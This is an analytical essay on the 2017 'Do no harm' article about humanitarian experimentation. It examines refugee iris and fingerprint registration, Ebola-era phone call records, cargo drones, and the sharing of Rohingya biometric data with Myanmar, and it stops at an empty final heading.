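# Humanitarian experimentation and "do no harm": the argument of Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald

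## What is humanitarian experimentation?

Humanitarian experimentation is the use of untested technologies and methods on people in war, displacement, epidemics or disasters, usually under the name of innovation. In *Do no harm*, a 2017 article in the International Review of the Red Cross, Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald argued that the practice has spread across many branches of aid work and that the aid sector does not recognise it as experimentation. They wrote that aid organisations, governments and companies try out new tools in emergencies without first showing that the tools work or what damage they could do, and that the people affected have little recourse if something goes wrong. In a companion post for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, they wrote that humanitarian innovation is often "human experimentation without accountability".

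Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald had each studied a case before they wrote the article. Jacobsen, a scholar of international relations at the University of Copenhagen, had studied biometric registration, which identifies people by fingerprint, iris or face before they receive aid. *Making design safe for citizens* (Jacobsen, 2010) examined how UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, scanned the irises of Afghans returning from Pakistan between 2002 and 2007. She argued that the programme put making the technology safe ahead of keeping the refugees safe. In her account, refugees in a dangerous border region lived with the errors, while citizens of more secure countries stood to receive the corrected product.

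McDonald, a lawyer who ran the text-messaging company FrontlineSMS, brought the case of phone data. His *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016) analysed the legal risks that responders to the West African Ebola epidemic ran when they sought call detail records, which are phone companies' logs of who contacted whom, when, and through which cell tower. Sandvik, a sociologist of law at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, had written about drones for several years. *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone* (Sandvik and Lohne 2014) traced the movement of drones from the battlefield into aid work, and *The Good Drone* (Sandvik and Jumbert 2016) collected studies of the story that drones "do good" and how it is used to make drone warfare look humane. The three cases in the 2017 article are thus subjects that its authors had already studied. The article offers them as illustrations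 and does not claim to survey the field.

### The principles and the duty to do no harm

Aid organisations work in places that armies, militias and governments control, and they get in largely on the strength of a promise about how they will behave. That promise is the set of humanitarian principles. OCHA (2022), in *Humanitarian Principles*, a note by the UN's humanitarian coordination office, defines the four:

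- **Humanity:** aid workers address suffering wherever they find it, in order to protect life and health and ensure respect for human beings.
- **Neutrality:** they take no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies.
- **Impartiality:** they give aid on the basis of need alone, the most urgent cases first.
- **Independence:** they keep their work separate from the political, economic and military aims of others.

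The four humanitarian principles derive from the fundamental principles that the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement proclaimed in Vienna in 1965. The UN General Assembly has since endorsed all four. Armed groups and officials are more likely to let an organisation's staff reach people safely if they believe it keeps to the principles, and staff with that access can check that aid goes to those who need it most. A new technology can put this access at risk even when it physically injures nobody, for instance if local people come to suspect that an aid agency's data ends up with an army.

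UNHCR's emergency handbook lists "do no harm" as a duty that complements the four principles. The phrase became common in aid work through Mary Anderson's *Do No Harm* (1999), a book about aid during wars. Her starting point was that aid given in a conflict becomes part of the conflict. An agency that favours neither side can still change the course of the fighting, for better or worse, and often both. Lessons drawn from her work include that an intervention's effects come from its details, and that there are always options. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald extend the duty from the effect of aid on war to the effect of new tools on the people who receive the aid.

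They take the content of the duty from the Sphere handbook, a set of minimum standards that many aid organisations share. The first of its *Protection Principles* (2011) is to "avoid exposing people to further harm as a result of your actions", and it has three elements. The form of the aid and the setting in which people receive it must not expose them to further physical hazards, violence or other abuse of their rights. Aid must not weaken people's own ability to protect themselves. Agencies must handle sensitive information in a way that does not endanger the people who gave it or anyone it might identify. The handbook illustrates the first element with dry food rations, which can endanger recipients because looters may want them; cooked meals may be safer. The third element bears most directly on biometrics and phone data.

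The Sphere handbook's wording is milder than "do no harm". It says agencies must "avoid or minimise" adverse effects, and adds that its principles are not absolute, since circumstances may limit what an agency can do. Using an untested tool that carries some risk does not in itself breach this duty, but failing to take serious steps to find out what the risk is does. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald also cite the political theorist David Campbell's old criticism that Anderson's approach can reduce minimising harm to "little more than a tactical question". They do not want their own argument read as a request for better risk management alone.

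### Proven methods, untested methods and the word "innovation"

The central distinction in *Do no harm* is between managing a risk and introducing one. An agency that uses a tested method in an unstable place faces risk, because roads may close, staff may flee and supplies may spoil. But it knows from earlier use what the method does, and the authors do not count such work as experimental. An agency that uses an untested method in the same place knows neither how the method works nor how the setting will affect it. The authors say that these risks compound each other. When something goes wrong, staff will also struggle to tell whether the method or the setting caused it, so they may learn little from the failure.

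Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald argue that in most industries whose products can seriously affect people, developers must prove that a technology works and assess its harms before they deploy it at scale. In humanitarian technology, they argue, wide use comes first and evidence comes later or never.

They hold the vocabulary partly responsible. "Innovation" in the aid sector can mean a new water filter, a switch from food parcels to cash, or a new way for staff to monitor a programme, and some of these have a long record elsewhere while others have none. People who propose an innovation may speak of its "testing phase", but they say such people avoid the word "experiment", and so avoid questions about who agreed to take part, who is watching for harm, and which laws on human trials apply. The label also helps in the competition for money, since donors want to fund innovation and may examine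 it less closely. Sandvik (2014), in *Humanitarian Innovation, Humanitarian Renewal?*, had already noted that discussions of innovation paid little attention to accountability, a main theme of humanitarian debate for two decades, even though innovation had become a field with its own experts, institutions and projects. This criticism of the word does not prove that any given innovation is untested, and a cash programme with years of evaluations behind it is not an experiment even if it is called an innovation.

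### Why emergencies attract untested tools

The oldest cause that Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald name is colonial. They quote the anthropologist Richard Rottenburg, who described the colonies as "vast experimental terrains" for unproven technologies. Modern fingerprinting developed in colonial India, where British administrators first used it in Bengal to make sure that only certified pensioners collected their monthly payment, and that each collected it only once. A century later, UNHCR used iris scanners for much the same purpose, to check that no returning Afghan collected the one-time assistance package twice. The precedent for drones is colonial air power. In *African Drone Stories*, Sandvik (2015) recounts how cost-conscious British officials in Africa welcomed aircraft as a substitute for infantry, and she sees a similar argument in the modern claim that drones are cheaper and safer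 than people on the ground.

These parallels show that rulers have long tried out methods of identification and surveillance on people who could not object. They explain less well what aid agencies do now. UNHCR could have chosen iris scanning for reasons unrelated to Bengal, and the authors do not trace a series of decisions connecting the two.

They find a closer precedent in a dispute over HIV research. In 1994 an American trial, ACTG 076, showed that giving the drug AZT to pregnant women and their newborn babies cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child by about two thirds. The regimen was too costly and demanding for most of the countries where transmission was highest, so researchers began trials there of shorter and cheaper courses, and gave some of the women a placebo. *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard on HIV Research* summarised the attack on these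 trials by physicians at the American advocacy group Public Citizen, who counted 15 such studies in eleven countries, nine of them African. The US government was funding nine of the 15 studies.

The objection rested on a rule called equipoise, under which researchers may give a placebo only while there is real doubt whether a better treatment exists. After 1994 there was no such doubt. According to *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research in developing countries?*, the two US health agencies that were the main funders replied that women at the trial sites ordinarily received no preventive drug, so the placebo group got the local standard of care. *It is not just about "the trial"* sets out the defenders' scientific argument that a comparison with the full American regimen would have taken more time and money, and might have led researchers to reject a short course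 that was less effective but still far better than nothing. Short-course AZT did cut transmission, by about half in trials among women in Asia who did not breastfeed, according to *Optimizing Identification and Care of Pregnant/Breastfeeding Women Living With HIV* (2026). Claire Wendland, in *Research, Therapy, and Bioethical Hegemony* (2008), places the dispute in the late 1990s. It led to new international ethics guidelines, at least one of which bars placebos where a known effective treatment is available.

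For Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald, the episode shows how framing a problem as a public health emergency can suspend the usual standards of proof. It only partly resembles their own cases. The HIV researchers had protocols and comparison groups, and produced results that doctors needed; the dispute was over what the researchers owed the women in the placebo group. The digital projects that worry the authors often have no comparison group. In both cases, the fact that people already receive little becomes a reason to protect them less.

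The same reasoning appears more generally in the feeling that "something must be done". In an emergency, the authors argue, decision-makers look mainly at the harm of doing nothing, so almost any attempt seems better than none. Following the sociologist Craig Calhoun, they treat "emergency" as a way of seeing events as sudden, abnormal and brief, which implies that outsiders must step in. Standards then drop both in the checks before deployment and in the evaluation afterwards. McDonald, as quoted on the website Responsible Data, called the result an "implied social license for experimentation". However, people can die while an agency waits for proof. The authors partly allow for this, accepting that an emergency could justify a faster or altered cycle of testing, typically within limits set in advance. They do not say how to weigh the harm caused by delay against the harm caused by acting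 too quickly.

The aid sector has borrowed the maxim "fail fast" from technology firms. A start-up launches an unfinished product, drops what does not work and tries again, on the theory that many cheap failures lead sooner to a success. Some writers on humanitarian innovation have urged donors to be less averse to risk and to accept failure in this spirit. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald base their answer on who bears the consequences. When a phone app fails, its investors lose money and its users switch to another, but when a food distribution system fails, the people in the queue go hungry, while its designers are usually far away. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald do not condemn all failure, but they call a failure bad when diligence beforehand could have predicted it. An organisation could apply this standard if it kept a record of what it knew at the start.

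Companies have their own interests in crisis zones. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald list publicity, entry into new markets while institutions are in disarray, and the chance to test products on "populations without typical recourse". Even a failed test can yield commercially valuable data. Sandvik's work on drones gives the fullest example. She describes how restrictions on civil airspace in the United States and Europe kept manufacturers from building up flight hours, while African airspace was easier to enter and medical deliveries improved the drones' reputation. Her essay relies largely on statements by industry and the press, which are good evidence of what companies hoped to gain. They can't establish whether a particular project harmed anyone, since a company that wants flight hours may still deliver blood on time.

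### Risk of failure and risk of success

People who assess a new tool tend to ask what happens if it breaks. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald add a risk of success, meaning harm from a technology that works as its makers intended.

Suppose an aid agency gives families in a camp a phone app that uses the location of every phone to direct them to the water point with the shortest queue. The app could fail and send a family across the camp to a dry tap. Even if it works perfectly, the agency now holds a live map of where each family is, and an armed group that obtains the map can find the people it is hunting.

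The distinction comes from Jacobsen's research on the iris scans of Afghan refugees. Jacobsen explained in *Political Violence and Humanitarian Technology* that a false match could lead staff to mistake a refugee for someone else and refuse them aid, while a correct scan created a digital record of the refugee's body that others might later exploit. A pilot project that measures only whether the tool works therefore cannot detect the harm the tool causes when it works, and making the tool more accurate may increase that harm.

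Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald stretch the term "risks of success", though. They also use it to cover the "success stories" that helped biometrics to spread, and the successful promotion of cargo drones that were still prototypes. Good publicity for an unfinished technology is a different problem from the risks of a technology that works. The first calls for more honest reporting, and the second for tighter limits on data or use.

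### How well the definition holds

In a single paragraph, *Do no harm* describes experimentation as a "defined, structured process to test and validate" new products or approaches, calls humanitarian work "by nature experimental", and denies that an uncertain setting makes a tested method experimental. These statements conflict. If all humanitarian work is experimental, the word does not distinguish the projects the authors object to from any others. Under the first definition, many of those projects are not experiments at all, because the authors' complaint is that nobody structured them or tested anything.

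On the most charitable reading, "experimentation" describes people's exposure to the uncertainty of an untested tool without the structured process of a proper trial. Someone who enters a trial accepts uncertainty, and in return the researchers have to explain the risks and let the person decline, watch for harm and stop if they find it, and record the results so that others benefit. People in a crisis who receive an untested tool get few or none of these protections, which on this reading the organisation owed them. The phrase "human experimentation without accountability" fits this reading, as does Jacobsen's careful remark that the Afghan programme "in a certain sense resembled an experiment". UNHCR itself had spoken of "experimental iris testing".

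If that is what the authors mean, they are partly asking for more experimentation of the proper sort, done earlier and with more structure. But they also object to the assumption that refugees or poor patients make suitable test subjects, and more structure would not answer that objection. The HIV trials had protocols and control groups and were still open to it.

Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald leave the boundary of humanitarian experimentation unclear. They refer to "well-known and tested" methods as if familiarity and evidence went together, yet an agency may use a method for decades without measuring its results. They do not say how much evidence a tool needs to count as proven, or whether evidence from a Swiss hospital would count in a camp in Malawi. They also do not say when a tool stops being experimental. They still described biometrics as having "significant experimental attributes"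 after UNHCR had used it at more than 125 sites.

Later humanitarian rules include what Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald demanded, but they leave these questions unsettled. A chapter of the ICRC's *Professional Standards for Protection Work* (2024) that also covers chatbots and artificial intelligence requires organisations to prove digital technologies safe and effective, and to consult the people affected, before using them at scale. Organisations must not use a technology if they cannot prevent or mitigate significant harm. The chapter's glossary defines neither "proven" nor "at scale". An organisation can hardly prove a tool safe for a crisis without trying it on people in one, so the rule leaves room for small trials. The chapter offers no procedure for such trials beyond a general duty to follow accepted ethical standards.

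## Which harms does the taxonomy set out, and does the Ebola phone-data case show them?

The taxonomy in *Do no harm* lists what can go wrong when an aid organisation tries out a new tool, and the organisation is meant to go through it beforehand. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald took the idea from threat modelling, a routine in computer security. Before engineers build a system, they write down what it will hold that is worth attacking, who might attack it and what damage would follow. The taxonomy has two tiers, harm to aid recipients and harm to aid organisations, and three categories: distribution of harm, resource scarcity, and legal liability and reputational damage. The article does not explain how the tiers and categories fit together. The first two categories mostly concern recipients and the third mostly concerns organisations, though an agency that spends its budget on a useless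 tool harms both recipients and itself.

### The three categories

**Distribution of harm.** Any system for distributing relief also determines who is harmed by its errors. A tool favours the people its designers had in mind, so an alert sent by text message helps those who own a phone and can read. The people who receive the tool also bear any new risks it creates, while people outside the crisis do not.

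Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald use the term "ethical variability" to explain why these risks fall on people in crises. The term comes from Adriana Petryna, an anthropologist who studied the spread of drug trials around the world. Sponsors recast international guidelines on research with human subjects as they organise trials in new places, which lowers standards and lets them recruit far more people far more quickly. Sandvik and her colleagues believe that aid organisations are now recasting ethical guidelines in a similar way, in the name of making aid fit for a digital era. They do not describe a particular guideline that an organisation weakened, so the parallel remains a suggestion.

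**Resource scarcity.** Staff, vehicles and money are short in a crisis, and whatever goes into a new tool is not available for anything else. The tool therefore has to do more good than the aid it displaces. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald add that the humanitarian sector has begun to treat data as a form of relief, and to count the data it acquires, or a product's commercial use, as a result. An organisation that measures its results this way can report success without having helped anyone.

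**Legal liability and reputational damage.** Emergencies do not suspend the law, including the law on human experimentation. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald say that organisations expose themselves to legal claims when they overestimate how well proven a tool is, underestimate the harm it may do, and fail to involve the bodies that regulate experiments on people. A failed experiment can also damage an organisation's reputation, on which its access to crises depends, and reduce people's trust in other agencies. The legal risk is uneven, since the article notes that the UN has immunity from litigation over its interventions.

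Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald write of "weighing" an innovation against these harms, but they don't say how much each harm should count or at what point an organisation should stop. Computer security engineers usually rank the threats they have listed by likelihood and damage. Without that step, two agencies could list the same harms for the same tool and reach opposite decisions. An agency can still use the taxonomy to identify harms it had not thought of.

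### What a phone record shows

The second case in the article is the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which infected 28,616 people and killed 11,310 of them, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald argue that the disease spread across the region because Liberians did not trust their government's health institutions, and that outside organisations mistook this lack of trust for a lack of data. Academics, journalists, governments and aid agencies then pressed for access to call detail records (CDRs), which the article calls "the data equivalent of fissile material" because they are highly sensitive and easy to trace to individuals.

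A phone company creates a call detail record (CDR) for billing each time a customer uses the network. Shibasaki (2017) describes these records in *Call detail record (CDR) analysis*, a report on Liberia for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Each record holds the parties to the call, its time, length and cost, and the towers used. It gives the tower's position, so everyone who uses the same tower appears to be in the same spot. Towers typically stand 400 to 800 metres apart in crowded areas and 2 to 3 kilometres apart in the countryside, so a single rural tower covers several square kilometres.

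Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald are right that call detail records (CDRs) cannot show Ebola transmission. Ebola passes through contact with an infected person's bodily fluids, and two people whose phones used the same tower on the same afternoon may have nursed each other or may never have met. The records also have long gaps. In the Liberian data, the average user generated about nine records a day, from fewer than three locations, and somebody who washed a relative's body without touching a phone would leave no record of it.

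Contact tracing, the method that did help to end the epidemic, relied on health workers going door to door to find the people a patient might have infected. CDRs lack that information. Phone records also could not replace this work because people shared phones and some carried several, as the anthropologist Susan Erikson reports in *Cell Phones as an Anticipatory Technology* (2018). Erikson and three graduate students were in Sierra Leone when the epidemic began, and conducted over 70 interviews for a project on the use of health data. People lent, swapped and passed on phones much as they did clothes or bicycles. A 17-year-old in the capital, Freetown, had owned six phones in five years, and had three at the time, along with numerous SIM cards. An HIV counsellor carried four phones, one for each main network, because calls between networks cost more. The records might therefore combine several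 people's movements under one phone, or show one person as several.

Mobile coverage was another problem. A map from late 2014 showed thousands of people without any signal in the part of Sierra Leone that borders Guinea and Liberia, close to the Guinean district where the epidemic began. Phone records would have missed these people, who lived in one of the worst-affected areas.

Erikson's evidence is limited because phones were a secondary subject of her project and her examples come mostly from Freetown. She also mistakenly writes that SIM cards store the records, which are kept in the phone companies' databases, but this does not affect what she observed about sharing.

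### Who obtained the records, and when

*Do no harm* alleges that the "humanitarian community" asked for phone records it had no legal right to hold, "under false pretences", and without proof that they would be useful. It also says that the effort wasted resources and complicated the coordination of the response. It says that the humanitarian community got the data "in some places", but does not name an organisation that received records, a company that supplied them, or a date.

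Reports from the time suggest that access to phone data was scarce at the height of the epidemic. In Liberia, new infections peaked at about 500 a week in late September 2014. The following month, The Economist's *Ebola and big data* described phone data as a promising tool that "lies unused". A second Economist article blamed several obstacles, mainly that nobody had used CDRs in such an emergency before, which made it hard to bring together people senior enough to decide. The ITU was holding a major diplomatic conference at the time and had added a single meeting on the subject at the last minute. The same article mentions a small pilot in Liberia under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That pilot is the clearest sign of possible access during the peak, but it does not prove that researchers received individual records.

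Wesolowski and colleagues, who argued for access to phone data in *Containing the Ebola Outbreak* (2014), did not have records from the three worst-affected countries either. They estimated travel in those countries using phone records from Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal and Kenya. The phone company Orange had released the Senegalese data in response to the epidemic, so at least one operator shared records early, though from a country with very few Ebola cases.

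Studies covering 2015 used phone records from the affected countries. *Population mobility reductions associated with travel restrictions during the Ebola epidemic* used anonymous CDRs from a leading operator in Sierra Leone for 20 March to 1 July 2015. For the ITU's project, three Liberian companies, Lonestar, Cellcom and Novafone, supplied records from June and July 2015, about 7.3 million a day. By then Liberia was in what Shibasaki calls the containment stage, more than eight months after the peak. His report presents the work as a demonstration of what such data could do, and ITU's *Big Data for development* likewise describes a project launched in 2015 that "showcased" the potential of phone data in Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone.

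The documented access to the phone records came late, and its purpose was mostly to study movement or demonstrate a method. This does not match the article's description of organisations using the records to fight the disease "in the middle of" the emergency, though it does not rule out earlier or informal transfers.

### Was the access illegal?

Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald state the legal charge inconsistently. Early in their account of the epidemic, they write that the episode "broke a wide range of laws", but later they write that the humanitarian community "likely accessed CDRs illegally". Their evidence can support only the second wording, which is still a strong claim about organisations they do not name.

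Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald refer to telecommunications rules, data protection law and tort law, under which people can sue for harm done to them. They draw on McDonald's 2016 study, which covers privacy and property law, including what happens when responders analyse people's movements without consent or send their data abroad. This kind of analysis can show which laws an organisation would risk breaking by taking the phone records. To show that an organisation did break them, one would also need to know what it received, in which country, and whether a regulator or an emergency power had authorised the transfer, and *Do no harm* provides none of these details.

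In the ITU's project, the operators prepared the data themselves. Under the project's design, the data then went to a "local collaborator centre", a role that the national regulator or licensing body usually fills. This official involvement makes the case different from one in which an aid agency persuades a phone company to hand over its customers' records, though it does not make a transfer lawful.

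The project's privacy protection was also weaker than its descriptions suggest. Each phone's identifying numbers went through a hash function, which turns a number into a fixed code that nobody can convert back directly. In a presentation on the same work, Shibasaki (2016) called it "impossible" to restore the originals. But a country has a limited number of phone numbers, so someone who knew the function's settings could run every possible number through it and look for matches. The code also stayed the same from day to day so that analysts could follow each phone over time. The data were therefore pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Someone who already knows a few places where a person was on certain days may be able to identify that person's code and use it to trace the rest of their movements.

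Shibasaki's 2017 report includes an example of what the analysts could produce. One coded phone stays in one place on 6 June 2015 until just after 4 p.m., then travels about 3.2 kilometres on foot, with a position for every minute of the walk. Most of that detail is estimated, because the software assigned phones to nearby buildings and filled in a likely route by road. The track could be wrong about where the person went, but anyone who identified them would still learn roughly where they spent the day.

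It is also unclear who removed the identities. According to the 2016 presentation, the phone companies did, but according to the 2017 report, the local centre retrieved the raw records and removed the private information itself. That would mean the data were still identifiable when they left the companies.

### The charge of diverted resources

Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald rank the diversion of scarce resources to ineffective tools as the most serious harm, and call the debate over privacy and security "a red herring for more serious harms". This is the closest the article comes to weighting the harms. The ranking is surprising because the article also compares the same data to fissile material, and the authors do not explain how they arrived at it.

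Diversion is also the hardest of the alleged harms to check. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald do not say how much money or staff time went into pursuing phone records, or how responders would otherwise have used it. Their source on the digital response is *Fighting Ebola with Information* (Fast and Waugaman 2016), a report for the US Agency for International Development with over 130 interviewees. It found that too many separate data platforms hurt the response. That finding concerns systems for managing information such as lists of patients, so it supports a general complaint about uncoordinated technology but does not show what resources were diverted to phone records. The report also found that digital information made a meaningful contribution in specific instances, though paper remained the norm.

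Erikson makes the complaint more concrete. She objects that people pressed local phone companies to use limited resources to get customer data to computer laboratories in Boston, when the companies could have been setting up communications for medical teams in the worst-hit areas. She plausibly describes a real trade-off but does not measure it.

The charges of illegal access and diversion are also in tension. If responders obtained few records during the peak, then few people's privacy was breached at that time, and little effort can have gone into analysing the data. That leaves the time that officials, companies and researchers spent arguing about access. Losing that time may have done serious harm in a month when infections were doubling every three weeks, but this is a smaller charge than the original one.

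### Modelling movement without tracing contacts

*Do no harm* describes two proposed uses of the records, coordinating the response and tracing contacts. The scientific case for access rested largely on a third, which the article mentions only briefly, when it denies that CDRs let anyone "predict the spread of the disease". Wesolowski and colleagues wanted to model how many people travel between places. If many people go from an infected district to a particular town, that town is more likely to see cases next, and health officials can send staff and supplies there first. Such a model doesn't require evidence that any two people touched. A tower's coverage area is precise enough because the model requires only the town people went to, not the house.

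This answers the objection about bodily fluids. It also weakens the charge of false pretences, at least against these researchers, because the data could in principle do what they proposed. Part of Erikson's criticism is also answered, because when a phone shared by a family moves from one district to another, somebody has still travelled with it. Wesolowski and colleagues acknowledged that phone ownership biases the data, and cited evidence that the bias has limited effects on general estimates of movement.

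The gap in coverage is a more serious objection to their model. People in an area without a signal do not appear in the records. In the ITU's own analysis, Shibasaki found that people moved more often between neighbouring villages on either side of the borders than to and from central areas. He concluded that tracking travel to and from the centres would not be enough to tackle an outbreak. Patchy coverage is most likely to miss these local journeys.

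Erikson also objected to the model's origins. The Ebola proposals drew on a study in which Harvard researchers used the records of nearly 15 million Kenyan phone subscribers to examine how travellers spread malaria. That study combined estimated locations with estimated rates of infection. Erikson argued that estimates are not good enough for Ebola, where responders must find a particular sick person. This is a decisive objection to contact tracing by phone. A forecast of which district to prepare next can be less accurate, but it must still improve on what local health workers already know about where people go.

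Nobody had shown this in 2014, and the models had an obvious weakness because they relied on travel in other countries, while the epidemic and the official response were changing how people moved. The Sierra Leonean study confirms that such changes could be large. Travel fell dramatically during a national "stay at home" order, from 27 to 29 March 2015, compared with other days. This is good evidence that a government can use CDRs to check whether people are obeying a lockdown. The fall in travel alone does not show that the order prevented infections, or that officials made better decisions because of the data.

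Governments have since used phone records in this more modest way. According to Flowminder's *COVID-19 supporting the Government of Sierra Leone with mobility data*, the operator Africell gave its subscribers' CDRs to a Sierra Leonean government directorate during the pandemic, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology aggregated them. Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit that had been among the leading advocates of access during the Ebola epidemic, tracked travel from April to November 2020 as a percentage change from February. Its privacy terms were stricter than the arrangements for the ITU's project. A presentation by Flowminder (2020) states that no individual-level data leaves the country or the operator's control, but the promise about the operator's control is hard to reconcile with Africell giving the records to the directorate.

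## What have refugee biometrics and cargo drones done to the people they were tried on?

UNHCR has used biometric registration for more than twenty years, so its effects are better documented than those of the Ebola phone data. UNHCR first tested it in Peshawar, Pakistan, in October 2002. Afghans going home sat in front of a camera for a few seconds, and software turned the image of the iris into a code and compared it with every code already in the database. People whose code was new could collect a travel grant, food and shelter materials in Afghanistan. Staff treated anyone whose code matched an earlier one as a repeat claimant and refused them aid. UNHCR at first scanned everyone over 12, but lowered the age to six in July 2003 because some adults were taking the same children on repeated trips.

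By October 2003 UNHCR had checked about 202,000 people and found about 1,000 repeat claimants. UNHCR's *Iris testing of returning Afghans passes 200,000 mark* (2003) announced that the technology had "performed flawlessly". UNHCR could not have known this, because it stored the iris codes without names to protect privacy. Jacobsen and Steinacker (2021), in *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age*, explain that a returnee whom the software wrongly matched could not prove that the stored iris belonged to someone else, and that no member of staff could overrule the result. Karl Steinacker had been in charge of registration and biometrics at UNHCR. He and Jacobsen write that the flaw came to light only fifteen years after the system was introduced. By 2021 the database held well over four million images.

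By UNHCR's own figures, the flaw led staff to wrongly refuse at most about 1,000 people in the first year, or one in 200 of those they checked, even if every match was false. The older methods also led to refusals, and interviewers make mistakes too, though a family can argue with an interviewer. In 2002 UNHCR turned away more than 73,000 families, over 22,000 of them because interviews and other checks indicated that they had already gone home with the package.

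### Why false matches grow with the database

Jacobsen warned in a 2015 paper that the Afghan results would not carry over to larger populations. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Rethinking the Use of Biometric Systems for Refugee Management* (2016), she calculated that a three percent error rate would produce 60,000 false matches among two million refugees. Three percent looks too high for the Afghan system, since it would have meant about 6,000 false matches in the first year, six times the total number of matches, true or false. Her underlying point is right, though, because each search compares one person with everyone already enrolled.

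Suppose that two different people's irises match by mistake once in a million comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search of N records is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N. This is about 18% for 200,000 records, 63% for a million, and 98% for four million. These figures are illustrative, and real comparisons are not fully independent, because a blurred scan may resemble many others. But even if the scanner's accuracy stays the same, an honest person is more likely to be falsely accused as the programme grows, so the last refugees to go home face the greatest risk.

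The Afghan system must have made far fewer than one false match per million comparisons. Enrolling 202,000 people one after another takes about 20 billion comparisons, which at that rate would have produced some 18,000 false alarms. UNHCR found only about 1,000 matches, so the true rate was at most about one in 20 million, again assuming that the comparisons were independent. At that rate, a search of four million records would still have an 18% chance of a false match. The true rate may have been far lower, but UNHCR couldn't find out because the names were missing.

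UNHCR's later system links each scan to a person, so staff can check a disputed match. But anyone who obtains the data can also identify the people in it, which the earlier anonymous design was meant to prevent. When the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, they gained access to American military devices holding identifiable biometrics of Afghans who had worked with coalition forces. UNHCR's earlier nameless codes were less dangerous, though someone with a second database linking irises to names might still have identified people.

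### Missed meals

Many later systems check whether the person collecting aid is the one who registered. The main danger with these systems is that the machine fails to recognise someone or does not work at all. *Do no harm* cites a 2014 assessment of the Kenyan refugee camps by UNHCR and the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), which found that "intermittent network failure" had caused food distributions to be delayed, disrupted or cancelled. Technical faults also left some refugees' files "inactive" or "pending", which held up their aid. Chicago Policy Review reports that in Mauritania, a problem with the registration system in 2013 led to 6,500 refugees being denied assistance. It is unclear how long people in either country went without food.

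Jacobsen (2021), in *Biometric data flows and unintended consequences of counterterrorism*, reports that when WFP began testing electronic food vouchers in Afghanistan in 2014, fingerprint checks in shops failed for about 5% of recipients, who were elderly or had sent someone unregistered in their place. Even a 5% failure rate matters because people too old or ill to collect food themselves are often among those who need it most.

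WFP also ran a trial in Somalia that came closer to a proper experiment. It suspected families of presenting the same children more than once to get extra rations, so it worked with experts from Michigan State University to take the thumbprints of 150 children in three places over seven months. WFP concluded that fingerprinting could work for children from about the age of five. The trial was small and produced a result before any wider use, as Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald recommend. Jacobsen still objects to such trials, because she doubts that people can freely consent when they depend on the aid. One aid worker told her that their organisation's consent form no longer promised to delete the data, because the organisation could not guarantee deletion.

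### Harm from accurate data

In the Dadaab camps in Kenya, designers set up the registration system to compare refugees' biometrics with those of Kenyan citizens, whom the state had registered to vote. *Do no harm* presents this as a risk that comes from the technology's success, but does not identify anyone harmed by it.

Weitzberg (2021), in *Gateway Or Barrier?*, describes tens of thousands of people in northern Kenya who cannot get a national identity card because their details appear in the government's biometric refugee database. One of them, Adan, has children whose birth certificates list a single parent, as if he had died. Many Kenyan Somalis had registered as refugees during droughts to obtain food and services. The database correctly records that they registered, but officials wrongly conclude that they are not Kenyan. A more accurate scanner would only make it harder for them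 to escape the old record.

According to *Machine Readable Refugees* in the London Review of Books, UNHCR officials had long hesitated to share information with the Kenyan state because they feared it would use asylum seekers' data for purposes other than protecting them. Data Rights Africa, a network that published Weitzberg's research, reports that UNHCR eventually gave the government partial access to its enrolment system under pressure. Refugees could hardly have foreseen who would see their data. Jacobsen recounts that when companies bidding to supply a new system asked about data sharing in 2013, UNHCR replied that whether it exchanged data with partners "is not relevant".

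The most serious documented case is in Bangladesh, where the data of Rohingya refugees reached the government they had fled. UNHCR and Bangladesh jointly registered those who had arrived since 2017, and UNHCR's *Operational Update Bangladesh* (2021) put the number at 852,701. Each received a Smart Card for collecting aid. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh then gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return.

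Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* reports that 23 said nobody had mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar. The other said an official had asked him, but he believed he would not get the card if he refused. According to The Vibes' *UN urged to investigate sharing of Rohingya data*, a printed notice did mention the sharing, but in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

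UNHCR rejected the charge in its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), which defended registration as critical to giving refugees assistance and protection. The agency said that staff had asked refugees separately about sharing data with Myanmar, and that those who refused had access to the same services.

Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how many of the 850,000 refugees were asked for consent. But UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with the refugees before registering them. People who do not know the risks cannot give informed consent, so UNHCR's defence fails even if staff asked everyone. The proven harm is that refugees lost control of information about themselves to a government whose army had driven them out. Showing that Myanmar used the data to hurt particular people would take further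 evidence.

The Rohingya case is an awkward example of experimentation, because UNHCR had been using biometrics for over fifteen years by then and the technology worked. A successful pilot would not have prevented the refugees' data from being passed on. They needed a rule against this, or a real chance to refuse.

### What refugees gained

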